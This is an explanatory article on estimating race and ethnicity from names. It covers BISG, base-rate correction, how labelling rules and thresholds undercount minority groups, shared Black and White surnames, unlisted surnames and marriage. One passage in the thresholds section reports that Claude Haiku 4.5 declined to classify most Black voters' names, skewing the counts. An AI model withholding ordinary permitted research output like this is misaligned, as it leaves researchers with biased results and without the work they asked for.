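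1. The population has some unknown share of White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and Hispanic people.
2. Each person's ethnicity is a random draw from those shares.
3. Each person's surname is a random draw from the surnames of that ethnicity, at the frequencies in the census table.
4. Each person's first name is a random draw from the first names of that ethnicity, at frequencies that are also unknown.

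They then used an approximate algorithm to find the shares, first-name frequencies and individual ethnicities that best explain the names. The shares started at the make-up of the US population. The surname frequencies were fixed from the census, which anchors the other estimates. If many people with mostly Black surnames are called Latoya, the model learns that Latoya is mostly a Black name, and this helps it classify a Latoya Smith. It learned that Latoya, Latonya and Deandre were the first names most typical of Black users, without using any individually labelled people.

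The team checked the method on 77,954 Myspace users who had stated their ethnicity. Adding up the census percentages for their surnames overestimated the share of White users and underestimated the shares of Black and Asian users. The model came much closer to the true shares and classified more Black, Asian and Hispanic individuals correctly. First names improved it further, mostly by separating Black from White users. The researchers had found these users by searching for each ethnicity, so the sample did not match Myspace's real make-up, but it could still test whether the method can recover an unusual mix.

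On Facebook, the estimate for the surname Lee moved in the opposite direction from the estimate in Florida. Asian people were overrepresented among Facebook's early users, so using the census figures for Lee would have given too few Asian users and too many Black users.

A more general procedure needs only a classifier's posterior probabilities and its old base rates. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) credits it to Saerens and colleagues, who published it in 2002. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps until the answer stops changing:

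1. Correct every person's probabilities using the current estimate of the base rates.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over the whole list to get a new estimate of the base rates.

In a hypothetical reference population, 20% of people belong to group B. A person with a name typical of B has an 80% probability of belonging to the group, and anyone else has a 5% probability. The target list has 1,000 people, 80 of whom have a name typical of B.

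Averaging the uncorrected probabilities gives (80 × 0.80 + 920 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000, or 11%. That is well below 20% but still too high, because the individual probabilities assume the old base rate. Correcting them for a base rate of 11% and averaging again gives 7.6%. Repeating this gives 6.1%, then 5.3%, and the estimate settles at 4%. By then the probability for a person with a B-type name has fallen from 80% to 40%.

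The second step has to average probabilities instead of counting labels. At the correct base rate of 4%, nobody on the list has more than a 40% probability of belonging to group B, so counting each person's most likely group would give zero members of B. Using that zero as the new base rate would rule out group B for everyone, whatever their name.

Sipka and colleagues also describe a method that uses a confusion matrix and gets to 4% in one step. If the classifier labels everyone with a B-type name as B, its recall for B is 80%, and it wrongly labels 5% of group A as B. On the new list it labels 8% of people as B. Writing p for the true share of B:

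0.08 = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p), so p = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 0.04

This method can give impossible answers on small lists. If by chance only 40 people out of 1,000 had a B-type name, the formula would give a share of −1.3%. Sipka and colleagues found such answers common in practice and proposed a version that picks the most likely valid share.

The divisor of 0.75 is the difference between the two rates, and a smaller divisor magnifies errors more. If 30% of one group and 20% of another had a given type of name, the divisor would be 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the share of labels would become an error of ten points in the estimated share. Because Black and White Americans have so many surnames in common, an estimate of the Black share from surnames alone is likely to be far less stable than one of the Hispanic share.

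Both methods also need a decent classifier. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM is guaranteed to find the true shares only if the classifier is fully calibrated on the population it was trained on. The confusion-matrix method instead needs an accurate matrix, which requires data on people whose groups are known.

### When the naming habits differ

Every calculation so far assumes that only the sizes of the groups have changed, and that each name is as common within its group in the target population as in the reference population. Sipka and colleagues call this prior shift. If name frequencies within a group also differ, changing the base rate can't correct the probabilities and may give the user false confidence in them.

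The assumption failed for the surname Lee. Between 2000 and 2020, Asian and Pacific Islander people grew from 3.7% to 6.1% of the US population. Applying the correction to the surname's 2000 breakdown predicts that about 54% of Lees in the four largest groups would be Asian or Pacific Islander in 2020, but the actual figure was 46%. Based on HowManyOfMe's counts, the number of Asian Lees rose by about a third while the Asian population nearly doubled, so Lee became less common among Asian Americans. Immigration had brought in people with other surnames. Between 2000 and 2010, the number of people named Zhang rose by 111%, Li by 93% and Khan by 63%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau.

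A group's names also differ from place to place, which is one reason BISG's independence assumption can fail. For example, most Hispanic residents may be of Mexican origin in one county and of Cuban origin in another. Chasalow and colleagues found that in Florida and North Carolina, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in name embeddings within a group. That is reassuring for those two states, although their method performed worse for most groups as the differences grew. The finding is weaker evidence about lists that select people by occupation or age.

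A list of academics is one example. Pipal and colleagues report that *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and found that errors in race were most frequent for Black and Filipino scholars. Part of the reason may be that journals publish people from many countries. A Nigerian economist and a Black American from Georgia may be in the same racial category on a form, but a table of American surnames describes only the American.

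Age matters mainly for first names. The most popular first names of babies born in 2020 overlap little with those of the whole population that year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026). A classifier trained on first names from the whole population would therefore be less accurate on a list of schoolchildren than its overall accuracy suggests.

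The balance of men and women on a list can also matter. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) found that surnames identify Asian and Hispanic women less accurately than Asian and Hispanic men, partly because many women take a husband's surname. For women whose partner was of another race (13.1% of Asian women and 5.8% of Hispanic women), using the maiden name instead improved accuracy, often by a lot. A mostly female list, such as a list of nurses, could therefore have the same share of Asian people as the country but fewer Asian surnames, and EM would then underestimate the Asian share.

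Finally, the categories may not match. The census table puts 4.2% of people named Lee in a multiracial category, while the survey of Florida voters has an "other" category with 0.1% of voters, so the Florida calculation above leaves both out. In Pipal and colleagues' North Carolina sample, 2,000 voters reported something other than White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and 60% of those chose "Other", a category the census surname table doesn't have. The correction multiplies an existing probability, so it can't produce one for a group that the classifier never learned.

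### The objection that the correction erases minorities

On a mostly White list, the correction lowers the predicted probability of every minority group, so the classifier misclassifies more of their members. On the contact list that is 3% Black and 74% White, a surname has to be about 84% Black in the national population before its bearer is more likely to be Black than White, counting only those two groups. Of the 1,000 most common surnames in the 2000 Census, only Washington was above 84%, at 89.9%, and the next highest was Jefferson, at 75.2%. A classifier that used surnames alone would therefore label almost nobody on the list Black, although 3% of the people on it are.

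A classifier that ignores the contact list's base rate and treats each person as a random American produces many false labels. For example, if a name's bearers are 60% Black and 40% White nationally, but about 22% Black on the list, then of 1,000 people on the list with that name, 222 would be Black and 778 White. The uncorrected classifier labels all 1,000 as Black and is wrong 778 times, while the corrected one labels them all White and is wrong 222 times.

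The correction makes fewer mistakes in total, but every one of them mislabels a Black person. Which is worse depends on what the labels are for. A health programme that wants to reach as many Black patients as possible may accept 778 unnecessary letters. A study comparing Black and White customers would largely compare White customers with other White customers if it used the uncorrected labels. Counting Black people requires neither set of labels, because the corrected probabilities add up to 222, the correct number. Much of the harm comes from turning a 22% probability into a label.

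The correction would also do less harm with a more specific base rate. If a person on the contact list with the name that was 50% Black lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black and 30% White, using those shares raises their probability of being Black from 16% to about 90%. But this helps only people who live near others of their group, and it makes the prediction worse for a Black person in a nearly all-White neighbourhood. For people whose surnames are missing from the census table, the prediction depends entirely on the neighbourhood's shares, and as Dasanaike and Imai point out, the missing surnames include some that are common in immigrant communities. An Asian voter with such a surname in a neighbourhood that is 2% Asian gets a 2% probability of being Asian, even if a human reader would recognise the name.

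## How choosing the most likely group undercounts minorities

The usual labelling rule, which gives each person their most probable group, removes members of small groups from the count even when every probability is correct. Suppose that 1,000 people on a list share three surnames, and that the classifier knows exactly what proportion of each surname's bearers are Black:

| Surname | People | Probability of being Black | Black people | Label |
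|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 10% | 90 | Not Black |
| Second | 60 | 40% | 24 | Not Black |
| Third | 40 | 80% | 32 | Black |

The list has 146 Black people, but choosing the most likely group labels only 40 people as Black, and 8 of those aren't. Accuracy is 87.8%, because 878 of the 1,000 labels are correct (810 + 36 + 32). Only 32 of the 146 Black people are labeled correctly, a recall of 21.9%. Adding up each person's probability of being Black gives 90 + 24 + 32 = 146, the correct total.

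No other rule could be more accurate using these surnames alone, since each label is already the best guess for its surname. But the rule misses 114 Black people and wrongly labels only 8 others as Black, so its count of Black people is 106 too low. With two groups, the rule labels people with a given surname Black only if most of them are Black, and most of the Black people on this list have surnames that belong mainly to others.

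Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, proved a limit on this effect. Compared with the summed probabilities, a calibrated classifier's labels can't overcount any group by more than the average probability it gives to groups a person doesn't belong to. In the example that average is 20.4%, and the labels overcount non-Black people by 10.6% of the list (960 labels for 854 people). If surnames carried no information, all 1,000 people would have a 14.6% probability of being Black and nobody would get the Black label. A classifier that was always certain and correct would get the totals right. Any calibrated classifier between these extremes can undercount small groups.

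### Undercounts in voter files

Florida's voter file records the race that voters report, so researchers can measure the undercount directly. Chasalow and colleagues ran standard BISG on the file, using the ethnic make-up of each voter's census block. Labeling each voter with the most likely group overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. About 14% of Florida's voters are Black, so the labels undercounted Black voters by roughly one in six. When the researchers averaged the same probabilities instead, the estimates were 1.4 points too low for the White share and 0.8 points too low for the Black share.

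Campaigns and academics often use commercial voter files in which a vendor has filled in voters' ethnicity. Dong and colleagues examined one from the political data company TargetSmart, which covers 261.5 million voters and gives both probabilities and a label for ethnicity. The label is the most likely group. The vendor leaves about 3% of voters uncoded, and the researchers labeled them by the same rule.

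In North Carolina, they compared the labels with the race that 6.4 million voters had reported. About 1.45 million voters had reported being Black, but only about 1.04 million were labeled Black, a shortfall of 28.2%. The paper's abstract gives this figure in "points", but it is a percentage of the number of Black voters. The shortfall equals about 6.4 percentage points of the electorate.

The labelling rule caused less than half of that shortfall. Adding up the vendor's probabilities already gave 16.3% too few Black voters, and choosing the most likely group removed another 11.9%. For two smaller groups, the labelling rule turned an overcount into an undercount. Asian voters went from 10.8% too many to 20.1% too few, and Native American voters went from 64.4% too many to about a third too few.

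Compared with the vendor's own probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of colour in every state except New Mexico and Hawaii. The District of Columbia was also an exception. The labels overcounted Asian voters in Hawaii and Black voters in the District, where those groups are the largest. Choosing the most likely group generally favours whichever group is largest, and in most of the country that is the White group. The same happens locally, so mostly White counties look even Whiter in the labels.

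Adding up probabilities removes only the error that labelling introduces. Pipal and colleagues tested this on their North Carolina sample, which is 25% Black by design. Using only surnames, WRU, a program that implements BISG, labelled 82% of the Black voters as White, and its labels implied a Black share of 5.5%. Its summed probabilities gave about 15%, still ten points too low, because the surname table assumes a population with a much smaller Black share. The summed probabilities from pyethnicity, which also uses first names, came within 0.3 points of the true share.

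Adding up probabilities is also difficult when names are missing from the table. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022) studied scientific articles by authors in the United States and found that 774,381 articles had a first author whose surname had no census figures. They recommend filling such gaps with the average group shares of the other people in the same data. But they point out that the missing surnames probably belong disproportionately to foreign researchers, many of them Asian, so using the average would undercount Asian authors.

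### Minimum thresholds

A sum doesn't help a campaign decide whom to call. The table below shows the results of several labelling rules for the 1,000 people in the example. The figures for the last two rules are averages, because those rules assign some labels at random.

| Rule | People labelled | Black labels | Correct Black labels | Accuracy among the labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely group | 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 87.8% |
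| Most likely group, if at least 80% | 940 | 40 | 32 | 89.6% |
| Most likely group, if at least 90% | 900 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Black label from 40% | 1,000 | 100 | 56 | 86.6% |
| Random draw | 1,000 | 146 | 44 | 79.6% |
| Fixed total of 146 | 1,000 | 146 | 61 | 82.9% |

A minimum threshold leaves out everyone whose highest probability falls below it. In the example, a 90% threshold gives the highest accuracy in the table but labels no one as Black. It keeps only people whose names are strongly associated with one group, and on this list those names are mostly non-Black.

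Kozlowski and colleagues tested thresholds on 1.6 million first authors. They combined surname shares from the 2010 Census with first-name shares from Tzioumis's mortgage list in several ways, then compared the number of authors labeled in each group with that group's summed surname probabilities. At a 90% threshold, all seven methods severely undercounted Black authors, and five overcounted White authors. Almost no common surname is distinctive enough to produce a Black label at that threshold, though Washington, at 91.6% Black in their data, is just above it.

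Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Kozlowski and colleagues warned that a low threshold would greatly overstate the number of White authors and a high one would exclude nearly all Black authors. A threshold can also overstate a minority's share. Among everyone in the census surname table, thresholds between 90% and 96% overstated the Asian share, because many Asian people have surnames that hardly anyone else has, so they stay in the sample while much of the rest of the population is removed.

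The summed probabilities in this study are a weak benchmark because they apply national surname shares to scholars. If Black people make up a smaller share of authors than of the national population, the sum overstates their number and makes the undercount look larger than it is. A manual check suggests that the base rates were off. Two people looked up 300 authors, 25 for each combination of group and probability band, and judged their race from photographs and CVs. Labels with a probability of 70% to 79% were highly reliable for Asian authors but often wrong or uncertain for Black authors. If the probabilities had been correct, about three-quarters of these labels would have been right for both groups. With only 25 authors per combination, the check can show little more than the direction of the error.

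Dong and colleagues found a similar drawback in North Carolina. An 80% threshold dropped 32.1% of voters. It labelled 92.8% of the rest correctly, compared with 84.4% for choosing the most likely group, but those correct labels covered only 63% of all voters. The errors in the group shares added up to 35 percentage points with the threshold and 15 without it.

A language model that declines to classify difficult names has much the same effect as a threshold, except that the user can't set the level. In the test by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave no usable label to 75% of Black voters but only 18% of Hispanic voters. Of the voters it did label, it classified 9.7% as Black, although Black voters made up 25% of the sample.

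### Separate thresholds and the order of labels

An analyst can instead lower the threshold for the group that the usual rule undercounts. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024), the preprint of Dong and colleagues' paper, cites a health-care study that picked a different threshold for each group. In the example, labeling as Black anyone with at least a 40% probability of being Black raises recall from 21.9% to 38.4%. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, but 44 of the 100 people labeled Black aren't Black. No threshold yields exactly 146 labels, because the next step down, to 10%, would label the whole list Black.

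When thresholds differ between groups, one person can pass two of them, and the label depends on which group the program checks first. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, had to resolve this when they labelled 5,670 computer science professors to study coauthorship. They combined three name-based tools, with thresholds that varied by group and by tool. If no tool's estimate met its threshold, they used the race a student perceived from the professor's photograph.

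Their program tries the groups in a fixed order and keeps the first label whose probability passes its threshold. Suppose one tool gives a name a 92% probability of being English, and another gives it an 80% probability of being Black. Both pass their thresholds of 91% and 77%. The program tries English first and counts English names as White, so it labels this person White. If it tried Black first, it would label the same person Black.

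The researchers tried all 40,320 orders of eight categories and compared the resulting labels with the self-reported race of 797 professors. Of these orders, 137 tied for the highest accuracy, with 733 correct labels each (92%). The researchers therefore couldn't use accuracy to choose among them, though tied orders can mislabel different people. The program identified only 60 of the 5,670 professors as Black, so few that a handful of extra errors among them barely changes overall accuracy.

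Most of the tied orders tried White or English names first. Barnes and colleagues say they chose one that labels non-White names first, to avoid labelling non-White people as White, but the order they published does this only in part. It starts with Southeast Asian and South Asian names, then tries Jewish and English names, which it labels White, and tries Black names last. The finished program often labelled Black professors as White.

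Choosing separate thresholds also requires data on people whose groups are known. Barnes and colleagues used a survey to choose theirs, and photographs for the names that no tool could classify. An analyst with only a list of names has no survey or photographs to use.

### Fixing the totals

Another approach gets the group totals right by design. The simplest version assigns each person a label at random according to their probabilities, so someone with a 10% probability of being Black has a 10% chance of being labelled Black. Dong and colleagues describe this in a preprint as by far the most common technical fix at the labelling stage in research on algorithmic fairness.

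Random draws waste information. In the example, they give the Black label to about 90 people who have only a 10% probability of being Black, and withhold it from about 8 people who have an 80% probability. Swapping the labels of one person from each set would keep the total the same and make both labels more likely to be right. More generally, Dong and colleagues proved that if the probabilities are as good as the data allow, no rule that labels each person separately gives the best available combination of accuracy and correct totals, except the most-likely-group rule when only accuracy matters.

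Their alternative labels everyone together. It sets each group's quota at the sum of its probabilities, then finds the set of labels that is most likely to be right within those quotas. If two people each have a 50% chance of being Black, one gets the Black label and the other doesn't. These are the results for North Carolina:

| Rule | Voters labelled | Accuracy | Errors in group shares, added up |
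|---|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold | 67.9% | 92.8% | 35.2 points |
| Most likely group | 100% | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Random draw | 100% | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Quotas for the whole state | 100% | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| Quotas for each county | 100% | 83.4% | 7.4 points |

Quotas for the whole state halved the error in the totals and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The same method lowers accuracy by 4.9 points in the 1,000-person example, where 46 of the 146 Black labels have to go to people picked arbitrarily from the 900 with a 10% probability of being Black. Probabilities vary far more in the voter file, so the method can mostly change the labels of people who were close to the boundary.

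Any error in the probabilities carries over to the quotas, which is why 7.4 points remain in the table. When Dong and colleagues repeated the work with public data, two of the models undercounted White voters so badly that quotas made the totals worse than the usual labels did. Quotas also correct only the totals that the analyst specifies. With quotas for the whole state, most of the extra non-White labels go to counties where many non-White people already live. Random draws, by contrast, give the right shares on average in any part of the list, such as the owners of a certain kind of car, without anyone having to specify it beforehand. A person's label under a quota also depends on everyone else on the list, so the same person could get different labels on different lists.

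### Training on equal numbers from each group

Developers can also change the mix of names that the classifier learns from. Xie (2021), in *Predicting Ethnicity from Names with rethnicity*, did this with Florida's voter file, whose 12.4 million usable records were 68% White and 2% Asian. The smallest of the eight combinations of race and gender, Asian men, had 104,632 records, so Xie drew that many at random from each of the others. This made each of the four racial groups a quarter of the training data but discarded 93% of the records.

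Rebalancing has nearly the same effect as lowering the threshold. With two equally large groups, a classifier chooses the Black label whenever a name is more common among Black people than among others. In the 1,000-person example, it chooses that label for any surname whose bearers are more than 14.6% Black. The second and third surnames qualify, so 100 people get the Black label, as they do with the 40% threshold.

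After rebalancing, however, the probabilities no longer fit the list. The three surnames now have probabilities of 39%, 80% and 96%, which add up to 441 Black people instead of 146. Simply adding up the output will therefore greatly overcount small groups. A user who knows the list's base rates can fix this with the correction for a new population, because random sampling within a group doesn't change its name frequencies. Xie's sample departs from this slightly because it also evens out the numbers of men and women.

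Xie's example probably shows such an overcount. Xie ran rethnicity on the names of American political donors and compared the results with published figures from ethnicolr, which was trained on unbalanced data. For 2000, rethnicity attributed 20.8% of the money to Black donors and 68.9% to White donors, while ethnicolr attributed 8.9% and 85.8%. Xie concludes that classifiers without the adjustment underestimate how much minorities give.

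That may be true of ethnicolr, but the rethnicity figure is hard to believe. Black people were about 12% of the population in 2000, so the figure would mean that they gave far more than their share. Rethnicity also identified only 68% of the White people in Xie's test, so it would classify about 68% of an all-White list of donors as White, which is almost exactly the share it reported for the real donors.

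### Equal error rates or correct totals

Rebalancing tries to make a classifier about equally reliable for every group, but a classifier that is equally reliable for groups of different sizes gets their totals wrong. Let A be the larger group's share of a list and B the smaller group's. Write a for the proportion of the larger group that gets the smaller group's label, and b for the proportion of the smaller group that gets the larger group's label. The share of the list with the smaller group's label is then:

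B × (1 − b) + A × a

This equals B only if A × a = B × b. In other words, the number of people wrongly moved into the smaller group must equal the number wrongly moved out of it. With the contact-list shares of 74% White and 3% Black, b must be 74 ÷ 3, or about 25, times as large as a. Leaving the other groups aside, different error rates give these results:

| White people labelled Black | Black people labelled White | Share of the list with the Black label (true share 3%) |
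|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.55% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.71% |
| 1% | 24.7% | 3.00% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 3.00% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.27% |

If a classifier labels 5% of White people as Black and 5% of Black people as White, then for every 74 White people and 3 Black people it adds 3.7 people to the Black group and removes 0.15. This more than doubles the group's apparent size, and more than half of the people labeled Black would be White. If the error rate for White people exceeds about 4%, the Black total will be too high even if the classifier mislabels every Black person.

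The last row resembles what the most-likely-group rule does. In the 1,000-person example, it mislabels 78% of Black people and 0.9% of the others. The first rate is 83 times the second, but there are only 5.8 times as many non-Black people as Black people, so the Black total comes out too low. Fixing the Black total at 146 changes the rates to 58% and 10%. Their ratio then matches the ratio of the group sizes, which makes the total right, but the labels still miss more than half of the Black people on the list.

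One set of labels can therefore give both equal error rates and correct totals only if the two groups are the same size or the classifier never confuses them.

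## Why some groups' names are harder to classify

A classifier can treat every group as equally large and still recognise some groups better than others. Xie trained rethnicity on equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Pipal and colleagues ran it on their North Carolina sample of 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters. It labelled 80.5% of the Asian voters correctly, 79.2% of the Hispanic voters, 71.5% of the Black voters and 66.3% of the White voters. Rarity lowers a small group's precision, but it can't explain why accuracy was lowest for White voters here. The most likely reason is that White and Black Americans share many names, so a tool that no longer favours the White label makes more of its mistakes on White people.

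### Surnames that Black and White Americans share

Most Black Americans have English surnames because of slavery. Slaveholders often imposed their own names, and many freed people kept or chose a surname that White families already had. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (2024) ranks surnames by how common they are within each group. Its top five for Black Americans are Williams, Johnson, Smith, Jones and Brown, while Washington, a mostly Black surname, is 18th. The same five have also been the most common surnames nationally since at least 2000, according to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026).

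Hispanic surnames are much easier to recognise. The ten most common cover 14.2% of Hispanic people, while the ten most common among White people cover only 4.4%. According to Demo Memo (2016), a demographics blog, 26 surnames covered a quarter of Hispanic Americans in the 2010 Census. Joshua Comenetz, who manages the Census Bureau's names project, attributes the clustering to the names' origin in a single language. This clustering helps a classifier only because few other Americans have these names, whereas millions of White people are called Williams or Johnson.

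A classifier that sees only a surname has to give everyone called Johnson the same answer. The best it can do is name the largest group among them, and it is then wrong about everybody else. Averaged over a whole list, the lowest error it can reach is:

lowest error = Σ P(n) × (1 − max P(r | n))

P(n) is the share of the list with the name n, and max P(r | n) is the share of people with that name who belong to its largest group. The same limit applies to gender tools on romanised Chinese names, because men and women share many of them.

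NameCensus, a private website that reproduces the 2010 Census surname table, gives the figures needed to work this out for the four most common surnames. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures and include only White and Black people. To adjust for equal group sizes, the calculation divides the White share by 5.2, because the country had about 5.2 White people for every Black person in 2010.

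| Surname | People | White | Black | Lowest error, actual group sizes | Lowest error, equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 2,442,977 | 70.90% | 23.11% | 25% | 37% |
| Johnson | 1,932,812 | 58.97% | 34.63% | 37% | 25% |
| Williams | 1,625,252 | 45.75% | 47.68% | 49% | 16% |
| Brown | 1,437,026 | 57.95% | 35.60% | 38% | 24% |

Across the four surnames, the best possible guess is wrong for 36% of people when the groups have their actual sizes and for 25% when the groups are equal in size. The difference in size therefore accounts for less than a third of the error, and the rest comes from the overlap in names.

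Equal group sizes also change who gets the wrong label. At the actual sizes, about 70% of the people with wrong labels are Black, because Smith, Johnson and Brown count as White surnames. At equal sizes, those three and Williams all count as Black surnames, because each is more common among Black people than among White people, so every error is a White person labelled Black. The labels for Smith become less accurate because the name is only about 1.7 times as common among Black people as among White people, compared with 5.4 times for Williams.

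More data on surnames would not lower these errors. For a randomly chosen American called Smith, *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (2018) describes the census shares as the "Bayes optimal solution", meaning no model using only the surname can do better. Surname-only tools were 63.5% accurate on Pipal and colleagues' North Carolina sample, a figure they call the ceiling set by census surname data. But that ceiling applies only to tools that use national base rates. In a sample with equal numbers of Black and White voters, a tool would be more accurate if it labelled everyone called Johnson Black instead of White.

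Tools trained on different data also tend to fail on the same people. Pyethnicity, which was trained on voter files, mislabelled 3,877 of the voters in that sample. When the three language models gave these voters a label, it was right between 11.4% and 21.3% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four groups at random. These people's names suggest the wrong group, so a more capable model also tends to mislabel them.

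Adding first names can help classifiers identify Black voters. When Pipal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only a first name, it correctly classified 43.1% of the Black voters it labelled, compared with 31.7% when it had only the surname. For every other group, the surname was more useful. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested Gemini on full names and locations, using samples with 2,500 voters from each racial category. Gemini identified 81.7% of the Black voters in Florida and 80.0% in North Carolina, compared with 48.8% and 53.1% for BISG. The paper attributes most of that lead to first and middle names.

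A later test partly supports this. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* compared Gemini with a version of BISG that also had extra name information, and Gemini's lead for Black voters shrank to about 15 percentage points. The two leads come from different samples, so they aren't strictly comparable, but roughly half of the advantage seems to have come from having more of the name.

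First names don't help classify everyone equally well, however. According to *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, it is poorer African Americans who tend to have distinctive ones. Michael is the country's most common first name and Johnson its second most common surname, and a classifier that uses only names can't reliably tell a Black Michael Johnson from a White one.

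### Surnames missing from the tables

The 2020 Census recorded 7.8 million different surnames, according to The Journal's *Asian surnames have been the fastest growing in the U.S.* (2026). The published table lists only about 2% of them, because the U.S. Census Bureau leaves out any surname held by fewer than 100 people. The listed names cover nine people in ten, but the remaining tenth is not a random sample of the population.

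Dasanaike and Imai checked the table against voter files from North Carolina and Florida, using one million voters from each. They report that 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters had surnames missing from the table, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. The Hispanic figure looks too low, because their breakdown of the same voters implies that about 76,000 of 253,000 Hispanic voters, or 30%, had unlisted surnames. For Asian and White voters, the breakdown roughly matches the reported percentages.

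Nothing about a rare surname makes it uninformative. The trouble lies in what a standard BISG program does when it can't find one, which is to fill the gap with the national base rate P(r). The formula then becomes:

P(r | s, g) = [P(r) × P(r | g) ÷ P(r)] ÷ D = P(r | g)

The two base rates cancel, leaving only the group's share of the neighbourhood. Everyone with an unlisted surname in the same neighbourhood therefore gets the same probabilities, whether the surname is Polish or Cambodian. Dasanaike and Imai found that, for Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, BISG barely beat a baseline that ignores both name and address.

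A human reader could often do better by noticing that an unfamiliar surname resembles familiar ones. Embedding-based BISG, or eBISG, which Dasanaike and Imai first posted in April 2026, does something similar:

1. A general language model called E5-Large turns each listed surname into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. It learned from ordinary text, so it needs no contact lists.
2. A small neural network learns to predict a surname's ethnic breakdown from its embedding, using the surnames in the census table as examples.
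3. For an unlisted surname, the network's prediction replaces the national base rate in the BISG formula.
4. For listed surnames, nothing changes.

A second version does the same for first names. A third embeds the whole name, including the middle name, and is trained on two million voters in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina who reported their race. The researchers tested all three on the North Carolina and Florida voters.

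The table shows errors for voters with unlisted surnames. Each figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between a group's estimated share of these voters in a census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people) and its true share.

| State and group | Standard BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, Hispanic | 12.24 | 9.58 | 3.03 |
| North Carolina, Asian | 6.15 | 5.46 | 2.75 |
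| North Carolina, Black | 9.98 | 9.59 | 5.32 |
| Florida, Hispanic | 8.12 | 7.28 | 5.34 |
| Florida, Asian | 5.25 | 4.21 | 2.73 |
| Florida, Black | 6.08 | 5.43 | 5.12 |

The surname embedding hardly reduces the error for Black voters in North Carolina, as expected if the spelling of their surnames gives little information about their group. The full-name version roughly halves that error. It reduces the error less for Hispanic voters in Florida, which Dasanaike and Imai attribute to the training states, where Hispanic people are a smaller share of voters. Gains over the whole electorate are modest because most people's surnames are listed. Among all North Carolina voters, the error in the Hispanic share falls from 4.54 points to 3.96.

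Some of this improvement may not need embeddings. Dasanaike and Imai illustrate their method with voters whose surnames are missing from the census table, including Martinez-Vega, Reyes-Vidales and Johnson-Cates. A program that splits compound surnames, as the CFPB's does, would find Martinez in the table. The model was especially confident about these examples, so they may not be typical, but a comparison with standard BISG run on split surnames would show how much the embedding adds.

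Missing names are the easiest cause of unequal accuracy to fix. Lowering the cut-off for listing a surname would help a little, but it could not go very low. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 62% of the surnames in the 2010 Census had a single bearer, so a table that listed them would publish individual people's answers. Making better use of the existing table helps more, but it works for surnames whose spelling indicates their origin, mostly those of Hispanic and Asian people.

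### Surnames that change at marriage

When a woman takes her husband's surname, a name-based classifier predicts her ethnicity from the ethnic breakdown of that surname. This has little effect on accuracy if they belong to the same group, but if they don't, the classifier assigns her his ethnicity.

Noah Dasanaike measured the effect in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (November 2026), using more than 38 million registered voters in the six states whose files record self-reported race. These are the shares that BIFSG labelled correctly:

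| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |

The gap between Hispanic men and women is 2.5 percentage points among voters aged 18 to 25 and 9.7 points among those aged 36 to 50, which fits the idea that marriage causes much of it. Asian women are harder to classify than Asian men at every age, and the gap widens from 5.6 points among the youngest voters to 12.6 points among those aged 51 to 65.

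Age patterns can have other causes, so Dasanaike also classified the same women under two surnames. Because voter files don't record who is married to whom, the study inferred couples by pairing a man and a woman who lived at the same address, were no more than 12 years apart in age and could not be paired with anyone else on those criteria. North Carolina's files from 2005 to 2026 gave the surname each woman had before she changed it.

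| Woman's group and partner | Correct with current surname | Correct with earlier surname |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, partner of another race | 10.9% | 50.6% |
| Asian, partner of another race | 13.5% | 40.1% |
| Hispanic, Hispanic partner | 72.5% | 66.6% |
| Asian, Asian partner | 72.0% | 67.6% |

The earlier surname worked slightly worse for women with a partner of their own race, so the large gains for women with a partner of another race come from removing a misleading surname. Even so, the earlier surname identifies only about half of the Hispanic women in this second group, and a smaller share of the Asian women. Some of those surnames may date from a previous marriage. BIFSG also uses the address, and many of these couples probably live in mostly White neighbourhoods.

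Marriage explains roughly half of the gap between Asian women and men. Leaving out women who share a surname with a partner of another race cuts the gap from 9.6 points to 4.9. For Hispanic voters, the same step cuts it from 6.8 points to 4.0. The study doesn't identify the cause of the rest.

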